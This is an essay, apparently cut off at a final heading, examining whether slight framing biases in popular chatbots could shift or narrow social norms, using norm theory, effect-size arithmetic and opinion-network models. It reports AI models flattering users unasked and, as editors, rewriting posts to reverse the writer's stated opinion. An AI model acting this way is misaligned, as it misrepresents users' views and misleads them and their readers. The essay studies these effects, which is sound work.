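# How small framing biases in widely used AI models may shift and narrow public norms

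## What is claimed: one model, many users, and norms that look neutral

A large language model writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and many people now ask them questions they would once have asked a friend or an advice column. The Sandy Times' *ChatGPT, should I text him back?* cites OpenAI's figure of about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. People who will never meet therefore get answers from the same source. Some researchers fear that a slight but steady tendency in that source could change what a whole population thinks is normal, or make its members more alike, without anybody noticing that someone had chosen a norm.

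When a woman asks a chatbot whether to stop speaking to her mother, the facts seldom settle the question, and reputable advisers frame it differently. Cleveland Clinic's *Going No-Contact With a Parent or Family Member* presents the step as self-protection, usually a last resort, and as "the ultimate boundary". Clinicians writing in Scientific American trace many estrangements to money, a clash of values or a controlling partner, rather than to a long history of abuse. Both descriptions may be accurate, but an adviser who starts from the first leads the woman to ask whether she is safe, and one who starts from the second leads her to ask whether she has been fair. If ten thousand people asked the chatbot this question in the same week and every answer started from the same description, the shared framing would be hard to notice. Each person would see only her own answer, given privately and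 in an even tone, whereas a newspaper columnist's readers know that the columnist has views and can compare notes.

The nearest evidence does not suggest that models would urge such a person to leave. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four small models' answers to 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship-advice forum with the highest-voted human comments. The commenters often told people to leave, while the models offered sympathy, hedged and suggested a conversation. The commenters' advice assumes that people have the money and freedom to leave, whereas the models' advice tends to assume that the relationship will continue and that talking can mend it. Van Nuenen calls the models' default "a portable alternative, not a neutral one". Most of the posts concern romantic partners, so the comparison cannot show how models answer questions about parents, and larger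 models may behave differently.

### The terms

A *norm* is a shared rule about what one should do, say or feel, which people uphold by approving and disapproving. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of the rule against staring at someone you pass in the street, which no law contains and newcomers learn by trial and error. A *contingent norm* is one that other reasonable communities or periods do not share, such as a rule about how much contact a grown child owes a difficult parent. The rule against letting an infant starve is near-universal, and a mother's diabetes is a fact rather than a norm. The worry concerns contingent norms, since few people would object to a model that favoured near-universal ones.

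*Norm enforcement* by a model covers its praise, warnings, refusals, softening edits and unstated assumptions, because all of these signal to users what is acceptable. AttuneBench, a collection of analysed conversations between people and models, contains an example close to the case above. A participant who had cut off contact with a lonely mother was thinking of helping her again. The older model GPT-4o-mini replied that the participant clearly cared deeply about her, and used the word "admirable" by its third sentence, although the participant had not asked to be judged.

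*Framing bias* is a consistent slant in emphasis, wording or selection, which can exist even when every stated fact is true. Answers about estrangement that always gave four sentences to self-protection and one to regret would show this bias. Even a pronoun may bring one norm to mind rather than another. Bicchieri contrasts beach posters in Italy, where sailors are asked not to pollute "your" sea, with Swedish appeals that refer to "our" environment, though she offers this as an illustration, not a test.

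*Default output* is what a model produces when nobody has asked it to take a side. Van Nuenen obtained it by sending each post with no instructions. For 500 posts, he then told the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, and the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. The models could therefore give blunter advice but did not do so by default. However, the same instruction also made them more inclined to validate feelings than to authorise action.

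The last two terms describe populations. A *mean shift* is a movement of the average opinion in one direction. *Homogenisation* is a fall in the variety of opinions or expressions across people. Suppose that five people rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it is to cut off a parent:

| What happens | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any influence | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28 |
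| Everyone moves up by 5 | 15, 35, 55, 75, 95 | 55 | 28 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 50 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 70 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 14 |

The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. Moving everyone up by 5 produces a mean shift but no homogenisation. Moving everyone halfway to 50 produces homogenisation but no mean shift, so a pollster who tracked only the average would miss it. A pull towards 70 produces both.

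### How approval and expectation uphold a norm

According to Bicchieri, a social norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and expect enough others to follow it there. People with these beliefs prefer to conform, provided that others do too. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm in this sense, because Bicchieri would brush hers whatever her neighbours did. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso distinguish an empirical belief about how others will behave from a normative expectation, which is a belief about what others think one ought to do.

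Beliefs about other people can be badly wrong. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. A chatbot's statements about what others think are one way it could influence a norm, for good or ill. Futurism describes a driver who used ChatGPT against his wife during a quarrel in the car. Its reply was that most marriage therapists would probably consider her responses "unfair and emotionally harmful". This is a single anecdote, but the reply has the form of a normative expectation because it implies that respected people think she ought not to respond that way.

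Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, put more weight on sanctions. They start from conventions, patterns that people reproduce because of precedent, such as saying "hello" into a telephone. A sanction is any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. Behaviour becomes normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, one that strangers across a society share, encourages it or discourages the alternative. They define sensitivity to a negative sanction by an inequality:

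p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m))

Here *a* is an action, *o* is the situation a person observes, *m* is the person's memory, and *z* is what the person has in mind when choosing. The memory *m′* is the same as *m* except that disapproval follows at least one earlier instance of the action. If the action is less probable given *m′* than given *m*, the person is sensitive to the sanction. This includes sanctions against other people that the person only heard about through gossip.

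The inequality does not require the disapproval to come from a member of the community. It only has to register as disapproval, and a model fluent in the community's language can produce that. Leibo and colleagues hold that models already sanction users by chastising them, refusing requests or explaining what language would be appropriate. Silence can teach too, since a companion chatbot that lets an extremist joke pass may leave its user thinking that people tolerate such jokes.

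They also give reasons for doubt. A slanted social media feed seems to show readers what their friends believe, whereas a conversation with a chatbot carries no information about friends. Users may also see the chatbot as a company's representative and so as a poor example to follow. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that established norms tend to persist because each act of sanctioning influences behaviour and sets a precedent for further sanctioning. They also maintain that no individual can change a norm alone.

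Bicchieri's account makes the obstacle look even larger. A chatbot's private remark changes a norm only if it changes what the user expects of other people, or if enough users change their behavior for others to notice. A woman who thinks the chatbot's answer reflects general opinion will revise her expectations, but she may not if she sees it as just the output of a product. However, a widely used model can give a very large number of people the same precedent to remember at once, which gossip cannot do. The theory therefore allows for this influence but does not specify its strength.

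### Where a steady tendency comes from

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, developers have a chatbot's model predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text, and they adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce its errors. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, point out that such text often overrepresents dominant languages and cultures and that next-token prediction favours common continuations over rare ones. On their reading, the resulting model drifts towards the norms of English-speaking, richer populations rather than a neutral centre.

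In the second stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and developers adjust the weights so that the model produces more of what the raters liked. If raters like reassurance only slightly better than bluntness, reassurance can still score higher on question after question, and the model can end up giving it routinely. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training reduces variety of style.

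A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and it can strengthen this tendency. If the model's odds between two continuations are 60 to 40, a temperature of 0.7, which van Nuenen took as typical, changes them to about 64 to 36. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more likely one. The wording of answers still varies, but everyone who uses that version of the model gets answers from the same weights.

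Developers can also write rules into a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question. Leibo and colleagues call such rules explicit norms and the effects of training implicit norms. The difference matters for the claim that nobody notices, because anyone with access to a written rule can read and delete it, while a tendency in the weights may not correspond to any written sentence. Van Nuenen considers safety training the most plausible source of the caution he observed, but his study design cannot separate its effects from those of the training text.

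### Why a shared norm is not in itself a harm

Populations need common rules, but for many of these rules it hardly matters which version people adopt. Drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, and carpenters can use each other's measurements if they all work in centimetres. Bicchieri treats such conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people mostly want to match one another. Social norms, in her sense, address harder problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Under a norm of reciprocity, people who expect enough others to cooperate prefer to cooperate themselves. A model that led more people to expect others to keep their promises would therefore help them.

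But Bicchieri observes that many norms bring no social benefit and are hard to remove once in place, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* adds that some are widely unpopular. Whether losing variety does harm depends on the subject. Having only one standard length for the centimetre harms no one, but families differ so much that a single answer about contact with parents is bound to be wrong for some of them.

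Who chose the norm also matters. Leibo and colleagues find something "relatively dystopian" in a law that would make models sanction impolite speech. They also consider the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that elected governments may legitimately try to change norms, as in campaigns against smoking. Such campaigns are public, and voters can end them. People have no comparable chance to dispute a default that nobody has identified as a choice.

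### The six links

The full claim holds only if six separate things are true, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Models have consistent tendencies. A slant has to survive rewording of the question and repeated draws, and it counts for more if competing models share it. Van Nuenen's four models all leaned away from the forum's advice to leave, though by quite different amounts.

2. Many people meet these tendencies. The number of users is only a ceiling, since a request to repair a spreadsheet involves no contested norm. The Sandy Times mentions a British survey in which more than one in five ChatGPT users discussed their love life with it. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 work on real-world use, has the example of a divorcing parent who cannot decide whether to comfort or discipline a crying daughter and writes to the model, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), "just tell me what to do here".

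3. Individuals are moved. They have to end up saying or believing something that they would not have said or believed otherwise. Saying and believing can come apart, because a person may send a letter that a model softened and remain as angry as before.

4. The movements do not cancel. If a model moves as many people up as down, by equal amounts, the average stays where it was. Variety may shrink all the same, as it did for the five people who moved halfway to 50. Rival models and human advisers can also pull the other way.

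5. The movements spread and persist. An opinion that fades within a week, and that its holder never passes on, leaves other people's expectations untouched.

6. Users take the tendencies for neutral. A population could shift without this, since people do follow advisers whom they know to be partial. But users who see a slant can discount it or go elsewhere, so the idea of an unnoticed change depends on their not seeing it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) names an illusion of neutrality among the hazards of taking counsel from a model, and lists the measurement of its effects in real settings as work that researchers have yet to do.

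## Arithmetic: when small effects add up and when they cancel

Suppose that a chatbot's framing moves each user's opinion very slightly. Whether the opinion of the whole population moves too depends partly on whether these small effects add up or cancel. Four calculations with made-up numbers illustrate both outcomes.

All four are measured in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals. The five people's ratings of estrangement had a standard deviation of 28 points, so on their scale a *d* of 0.02 would be about half a point and a *d* of 0.14 about four points.

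### Many advisers or one

Imagine 10,000 advisers, each with the same number of clients and each with a bias that moves those clients' opinions up or down. The biases centre on zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. If they are independent of one another, most of them cancel, because the average of *N* independent biases has a standard deviation of

σ/√N = 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001

The population's average opinion therefore moves by only about 0.001, though a typical client moves a hundred times as much. Suppose instead that everyone consults a single adviser whose bias is 0.1. This adviser is no more biased than the others, but all the clients move by 0.1 in the same direction, and so does the average. To reduce this shift, we would have to add independent advisers rather than more clients.

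Advisers may also share part of their bias. If each pair of biases has correlation *c*, the standard deviation of their average is σ√(c + (1 − c)/N). A correlation of 0.01 raises it from 0.001 to about 0.010, and rival chatbots that learned from much the same text could easily have biases more correlated than that. There are also few chatbots, and five equally popular ones with independent biases would leave a typical shift of about 0.045. If one of the five had 60% of the users and the others 10% each, the shift would be about 0.063.

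### Moving people across a line

A small shift in average opinion matters more when many people are close to a decision. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution and exactly half the population finds some practice acceptable. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations towards acceptance raises that share to 50.8%. A shift of 0.14, a figure from experiments in which nobody had asked the models to persuade, raises it to 55.6%.

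The smaller shift is 0.8 percentage points in a country of any size. Among 100 million adults, it changes the answers of about 800,000 people. A shift this small could reverse a close referendum, but someone trying to guess what the neighbours think could hardly tell 50% from 51%.

The result also depends on where the line between accepting and rejecting a practice falls. If only 2.3% of people accept the practice, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations adds just 0.9 percentage points, because few people are near the line, but it increases the number who accept it by 38%. A modest shift in the average can thus produce a large proportional rise in a rare view, provided that opinion follows the bell curve that far from the middle.

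### Repetition and forgetting

People consult chatbots repeatedly, and they also forget. Let δ be the push that a person receives in each period, say a month, and let *r* be the share of the accumulated shift that remains from one period to the next. After *k* periods the total is δ(1 − r^k)/(1 − r), which settles at δ/(1 − r) if the person goes on using the model. With a push of 0.02, the shift develops as follows:

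| Periods | Half retained (r = 0.5) | Nine tenths retained (r = 0.9) | Everything retained (r = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.176 | 0.400 |
| Final value | 0.040 | 0.200 | no limit |

A final shift of 0.2 would move 7.9% of an evenly split population across the line, about ten times as many as a single push. Doubling the push would double the final shift, and so would raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95, but researchers who measure opinion only once cannot tell these two rates apart. Retention also determines how much of the shift remains after someone stops using the chatbot. Ten periods later, about a third is left at *r* = 0.9 and almost none at *r* = 0.5.

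### A push and a pull

So far every user has received the same push, which leaves variety unchanged, as it did when the five raters all moved up by 5. (If only half the population uses the model, variety even increases slightly, because users and non-users drift apart.) A pull works differently. Suppose that each period moves a person's opinion *x* 5% of the way towards a point *p*:

new x = x + 0.05(p − x) = 0.95x + 0.05p

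The term 0.05*p* is the same for everybody, so it does not affect the spread. The factor 0.95 shrinks every difference between two people by 5% each period. After ten periods the standard deviation has fallen to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original size, although nobody has moved more than 5% of the remaining distance to *p* in any one period.

This holds only if nothing restores the differences. Suppose the population starts with a standard deviation of 1, and family, work and other reading add new, independent differences in each period. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the population's standard deviation settles at about 0.64. If they have a standard deviation of 0.31, the population's spread does not shrink at all. The narrowing also depends on *p* being the same for everyone. If each person had a separate adviser with a different favourite point, the same pull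 would eventually leave the clients as varied as their advisers.

### A tiny effect on 61 million people

In one measured case, a very small effect produced a large total. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested a get-out-the-vote message on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional election. Nearly all of the 61 million users saw a version with up to six profile pictures of friends who had already reported voting. About 600,000 randomly chosen users saw the same message without the friends' pictures, and another 600,000 served as a control group (Kiderra, 2012).

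People may report voting when they have not, so the researchers checked about 6 million users against public voting records. *Yahtzee* describes the matching procedure, which kept users anonymous. National Geographic reports that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' pictures than in either of the other groups. It multiplied 0.39% by 61 million to get 238,000 extra votes.

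The researchers' own estimate of the direct effect was about 60,000 votes. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which reports a repeat of the experiment in 2012, explains the method. The researchers multiply the effect by the number of users who received the message and whose voting records they could match, then divide by 0.40, because their records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters. They assume no effect on users whose records they could not match. The 2010 figures give 0.0039 × 6 million / 0.40, or about 58,500. The same effect of 0.39 percentage points therefore gives totals that differ by a factor of four, depending on which users it is assumed to apply to. Recipients' influence on their friends added an estimated 280,000 votes, and Bond and colleagues found nearly all of this influence between close friends.

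The 2012 repeat took place during a presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among some 14.5 million matched users assigned to the full treatment and 73.91% among 150,139 assigned to none. Even with samples this large, the 0.17-point difference could have been chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.40. After Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the treatment added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. They had expected a weaker effect than in 2010 because presidential campaigns already heavily target the few remaining non-voters. The estimate was lower than in 2010, but the difference was not statistically significant.

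The experiment shows that a tiny average effect on behaviour can be real and can add up to a large number of people. But it is a favourable case, because every message pushed in the same direction and the effect had to last only until the polls closed. The message that worked was also about friends, unlike a chatbot's answer. The version without pictures is closer to a chatbot's answer, and it had no detectable effect. However, if about a tenth of its recipients were matched to voting records, as in the experiment overall, that comparison involved only some 60,000 people on each side and could have missed an effect of several tenths of a percentage point.

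### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for about forty years over when this kind of multiplication is legitimate. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, took up the question after an argument with a colleague about luck in sport. He asked how much of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in a single baseball at-bat comes from differences in the batters' skill. Major-league batters get a hit about 27% of the time, and their true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.025. An outcome scored as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss has a variance of 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.197. The share due to skill is therefore

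0.025²/0.197 ≈ 0.0032

or about a third of 1%. When Abelson asked Yale's psychologists and graduate students to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%.

Skill nevertheless matters a great deal over a season. A player bats hundreds of times, so good and bad luck tend to cancel while skill stays the same. Similarly, independent biases cancel but a shared one does not. Abelson thought the persuasive effects of advertising might accumulate in a similar way. He required good statistical evidence that the effect is above zero and substantial potential for it to accumulate.

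Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, turned this into a general guideline. They judge a correlation of 0.05, or a *d* of about 0.1, to be very small for explaining a single event but potentially consequential "in the not-very long run". A baseball player has about 550 at-bats in a season. A student new to a dormitory who has 20 social encounters a day has that many encounters in less than a month, so even a slight advantage from being agreeable could soon affect her popularity. They apply the same reasoning across people, using the example of a political consultant who must choose between two television advertisements for an audience of 30 million. If the advertisements differ in effectiveness by a correlation of 0.05, they call the choice "obviously consequential". With an evenly split audience, the better advertisement would win over about 1.2 million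 more viewers, but only if the difference holds for all 30 million and lasts until they vote.

*Small Effects* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2022) argues that psychologists should normally expect small effects. Complex behaviour has many causes, so each is likely to contribute little, and journals that insist on large effects encourage researchers to inflate their results.

The replies objected to assuming that small effects matter, but did not defend the old habit of dismissing them. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worried that psychologists had begun to accept every small effect as important. Of the 48 works that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect size, and none considered arguments against its importance. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable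 Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, insisted that anyone who claims small effects accumulate must show it, or at least say what would prove the claim wrong. They also warned that in a large enough data set everything correlates with everything else, with correlations perhaps as high as 0.10 in some fields. A *d* of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07. A survey that found a difference this small between chatbot users and other people would therefore prove little, but a well-run randomised experiment would not face this objection.

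Berggren and Flake (2026) challenge the baseball example in the most recent contribution, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*. They point out that a batter's true average and his long-run results are the same thing, so nothing else is left to explain them. Over 1,000 at-bats, skill explains about 75% of the variance. But suppose that just 5% of the variance that skill leaves unexplained in a single at-bat came from other stable causes. Skill would then explain only about 6% after 1,000 at-bats. Most psychological outcomes do have other stable causes. Effects can even shrink over time if part of what a study measures is a passing state, such as a good mood that day.

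I think this objection does less damage to the claim about norms than to the claims that Berggren and Flake had in mind.

Share of variance measures how well a cause accounts for differences between people. A push that reached everyone equally would account for none of those differences but would still move the average. Berggren and Flake themselves cite aspirin, which cut the risk of a heart attack from 1.71% to 0.93%, although its correlation with avoiding one is just 0.034. Their argument does count against the idea that chatbot use would determine who holds which opinion.

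### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying a small effect by a large population is safe only if the individual effects go in the same direction, persist, do not saturate and provoke no backlash. The calculation must also count only the people exposed to the effect. If a fifth of the population discusses estrangement with a model, and the model moves those people by 0.14, the population average moves by only 0.028.

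The same answer from a model can move people in opposite directions, so that their shifts partly cancel. If 60% of users move up by 0.05 and 40% move down by 0.05, the average rises by 0.01. Anvari and colleagues cite American marriage programmes that had a positive effect at one site, no effect at six and a negative effect at another. The designers had relied on research with middle-class couples, but the programmes served poorer people, who did not always give marriage quality the same priority.

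The effect of repeated pushes can fade because people forget, and also because they get used to a message. Suppose that *r* is 0.9 but each push is only 80% as strong as the one before. The shift then peaks at about 0.054 after six periods and fades towards zero, instead of settling at 0.2. Funder and Ozer accept that many effects level off in this way, but argue that the consequences may still accumulate. In their example, a woman comes home from a job she dislikes with slightly less self-control. She recovers by morning, but the extra quarrels may harm her marriage within two years. Similarly, a daughter who stops speaking to her mother after a conversation with a chatbot may find it hard to repair the relationship, even if the opinion that led to the break lasted only a week.

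Saturation means that further exposure adds little. Anvari and colleagues describe an experiment by Stanley Milgram and colleagues in which passers-by were more likely to look up at an empty sky if a group was already doing so, but groups of more than five had little additional influence. Likewise, if a user already hears from friends, magazines and television that estrangement is self-protection, hearing it from a chatbot too may change their view very little.

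When people resist an attempt to change their views, the backlash can cancel even a large effect. Backlash is probably less likely when people do not notice any attempt, so a slant that passes for neutral advice may meet less resistance than an advertisement.

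## Models of spread through social networks and feedback

The calculations so far treated each user separately. But people also influence one another, and developers may retrain chatbots on text that people wrote with a chatbot's help. Either process could amplify a small bias or gradually erase it. Researchers have built mathematical models of both processes. The models predict that a population's views will converge under different conditions, largely because they are based on different assumptions about what keeps people's views different.

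### How opinions settle among friends

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a widely used model of opinion change in 1990. It represents a person's opinion on a topic as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Everyone starts with an innate opinion, hears what others think, and updates at each step:

x_i(t + 1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person *i*'s opinion at step *t*, and x_i(0) is their innate opinion. W_ij is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's shares add up to 1. λ_i is person *i*'s stubbornness, the weight that their innate opinion keeps at every step.

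Suppose that half of a large group starts at 0.2 and half at 0.8, that everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, and that everyone listens to the whole group equally. The average opinion they hear is 0.5. Those who started at 0.2 move to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41, and the others move to 0.59. The average is still 0.5, so nobody moves again. Conversation alone has shrunk the gap between the camps from 0.6 to 0.18 without changing the average. With no stubbornness, everyone would have ended at 0.5. If each camp had listened only to its own members, nobody would have moved.

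### An editor between friends

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI that edits what people say to each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users such a tool to rewrite their posts, but it has since withdrawn it. Such editing avoids one of Leibo and colleagues' doubts, that a conversation with a chatbot carries no information about one's friends. An edited post appears under a friend's name, and readers may take it for the friend's own view.

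Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested whether such editing is slanted. They gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They instructed the models to turn an argument into a post or improve an existing Twitter post while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers per topic then scored each text from 0 to 1 by comparing it with human texts for and against. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

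Most combinations of model and topic showed a statistically significant bias. On the six Twitter topics, Gemma 3 12B pushed opinions towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. A model's bias as an editor correlated moderately with the opinion it gave when asked for a statement on the topic (r = 0.41). Atheism was an exception. The models wrote favourable statements about it but tended to make posts less favourable to it when editing, so an auditor who only asked models for their opinions would have predicted the wrong direction of bias.

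These figures exclude edits that moved a post across the midpoint, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to publish them, but such edits were common. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored in favour, and under 1% of the posts in favour into posts that scored against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, the figures were 19% and under 1%. One tweet expressed mock alarm about cracking ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version kept the alarm but replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction".

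Since the edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, part of the bias may be general positivity rather than a political leaning. Classifier errors could also contribute. On the Twitter topics, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 82% for feminism to 92% for climate change, and they might misclassify polished prose as approval. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the scores by instructing Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the bias moved in the expected directions. The scores therefore respond to ideology, but a constant error could still make every polished text look more favourable. Such an error would not explain the results for atheism, or those for the death penalty, where Gemma reversed 22% of the arguments in favour and almost none of those against.

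### How the network multiplies a bias

To work out the consequences, Tsirtsis and colleagues replace each opinion that people hear with an edited version. In the simplest case, the edit is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the *neutral point*, the one opinion that the editor leaves unchanged, and 1 − *m* is the strength of the pull towards it. The paper compares the editor to an "invisible neighbor" who has a fixed opinion and talks to everyone. The same equation can describe an AI that explains posts to readers, like the feature on X that the paper also audits.

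The effect on the average follows in a few lines. Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and that everyone has the same total influence on others, as happens when friends influence each other equally. Let x̄ be the average innate opinion and *a* the average once opinions have settled. Averaging the update rule over the population gives

a = λx̄ + (1 − λ)(ma + (1 − m)ν)

Without an editor, *m* is 1 and *a* equals x̄. With one, subtracting x̄ from both sides and collecting the terms in a − x̄ gives

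a − x̄ = (1 − m)(ν − x̄) × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The factor (1 − m)(ν − x̄) is the *one-off bias*, the average change if the AI edited everyone's innate opinion once. The network multiplies this bias by the fraction. With a stubbornness of 0.3, *m* = 0.9, a neutral point of 0.7 and an average innate opinion of 0.5, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The fraction is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.89, so the average opinion eventually moves by about 0.038.

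The multiplication works like the retention of repeated pushes in the earlier arithmetic. In each round, people absorb 70% of the editor's push of 0.02, and a share *r* = m(1 − λ) = 0.63 of the accumulated shift survives into the next round. Stubbornness lowers both figures, so it matters a great deal:

| Stubbornness λ | Multiplier | Final shift from a one-off bias of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.095 |
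| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.008 |

The multiplier exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible once stubbornness (λ) reaches 0.5. The network therefore shrinks the bias among people who give their own starting point at least as much weight as everything they hear.

Whether the editor also reduces variety depends on who listens to whom. In the fully mixed group above, everyone hears the same average, so an editor with these settings moves both camps up by 0.038 and leaves the gap between them at 0.18. If the camps listen only to themselves, the editor moves them from 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.29 and 0.78. The average shifts by the same 0.038, but the gap falls from 0.60 to 0.49. In this model, a shared editor can therefore bring the views of two groups closer together even if the groups never speak to each other.

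### Simulations, and what they assume

Real networks are less regular, and real edits do not follow a straight line, so Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the model on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links. They estimated the editing curves from Gemma's actual edits, assigned innate opinions at random, and had 60% of users pass every post through the editor. On abortion, the long-run average opinion always moved in the direction of the editor's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the editor favoured the minority. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

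The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not what Twitter users did. The 8.9 is also the maximum over many settings. In the simple formula, a weak editor's multiplier is close to (1 − λ)/λ, so a multiplier of 8.9 would require a stubbornness λ of about 0.1. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments and real-world data that support the Friedkin-Johnsen model in general, but they did not measure how stubborn people are when they read edited posts.

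The derivation also assumes that the AI edits every post. If only a share φ of people use the AI, and they mix evenly with non-users, the pull weakens from 1 − *m* to φ(1 − *m*). With the numbers above, the final shift falls from 0.038 to about 0.025 at 60% adoption and to under 0.005 at 10%.

In a variant of the simulation, people became less stubborn as the opinions around them moved away from their own, and people with strong opinions used the editor less. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the editor's bias. But it moved less when people lost their stubbornness more easily, the opposite of what one would expect from the table.

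The model leaves out people's reactions to the edits, which may matter more. Writers can reject an edit, and readers may discount a post if they suspect AI was involved. The editing curves also come from the classifiers' scores, so any errors in those scores carry over into the simulated opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform.

In the averaging model, a population always moves towards the editor's neutral point, but interaction can change the direction of a bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had copies of a language model play a game in pairs, in which both scored if they chose the same word. Groups often amplified a single copy's preference, but sometimes reversed it or developed a preference that single copies lacked. A lone copy of Llama preferred "straight"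 to "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The players were programs rewarded for matching, so the results do not describe people, but they show that a bias measured in single answers may poorly predict how a group of interacting agents will behave.

### When everyone uses the same adviser

*Monoculture* means that many people or organisations rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. It can do harm even if nobody's opinion changes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some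 algorithms are accurate enough that both firms adopt them, yet the firms make worse hires overall than they would with two independent recruiters.

An invented example shows how firms can make worse hires overall by sharing a more accurate algorithm. Two firms take turns hiring from three candidates, two good and one bad. Each firm's recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 15% of the time and second 30% of the time, while the algorithm does so 12% and 29% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But over 1,000 rounds of hiring, the two firms would make about 1,595 good hires with independent recruiters and about 1,590 if both used the algorithm. With the shared algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent recruiter would give it their own top choice among the remaining candidates. Similarly, a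 woman who asks her sister for a second opinion gains little if the sister asks the same chatbot.

The loss in this example is only a third of 1%, and it would disappear if the algorithm were clearly better than the recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines a broader hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It proves a limit on the loss. A later work on linguistic monoculture reports this limit as a factor of two, which means the market always achieves at least half of the best possible result.

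A small average loss can still fall on the same people every time. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. If two firms each reject half of all applicants independently, 25% of applicants are rejected by both. If the firms use identical systems, 50% are rejected by both, and the ratio is 2.

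Bommasani and colleagues expected shared components to raise this ratio. Sharing training data did so reliably in three data sets, but building different systems on the same general-purpose model gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted the model. Training only a thin final layer led to more uniform failures than adjusting all the weights. People who use the same chatbot do not usually adjust its weights, so the failures they encounter may also be more uniform, though the models in this test were much older and smaller than current chatbots.

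### When the model learns from its users

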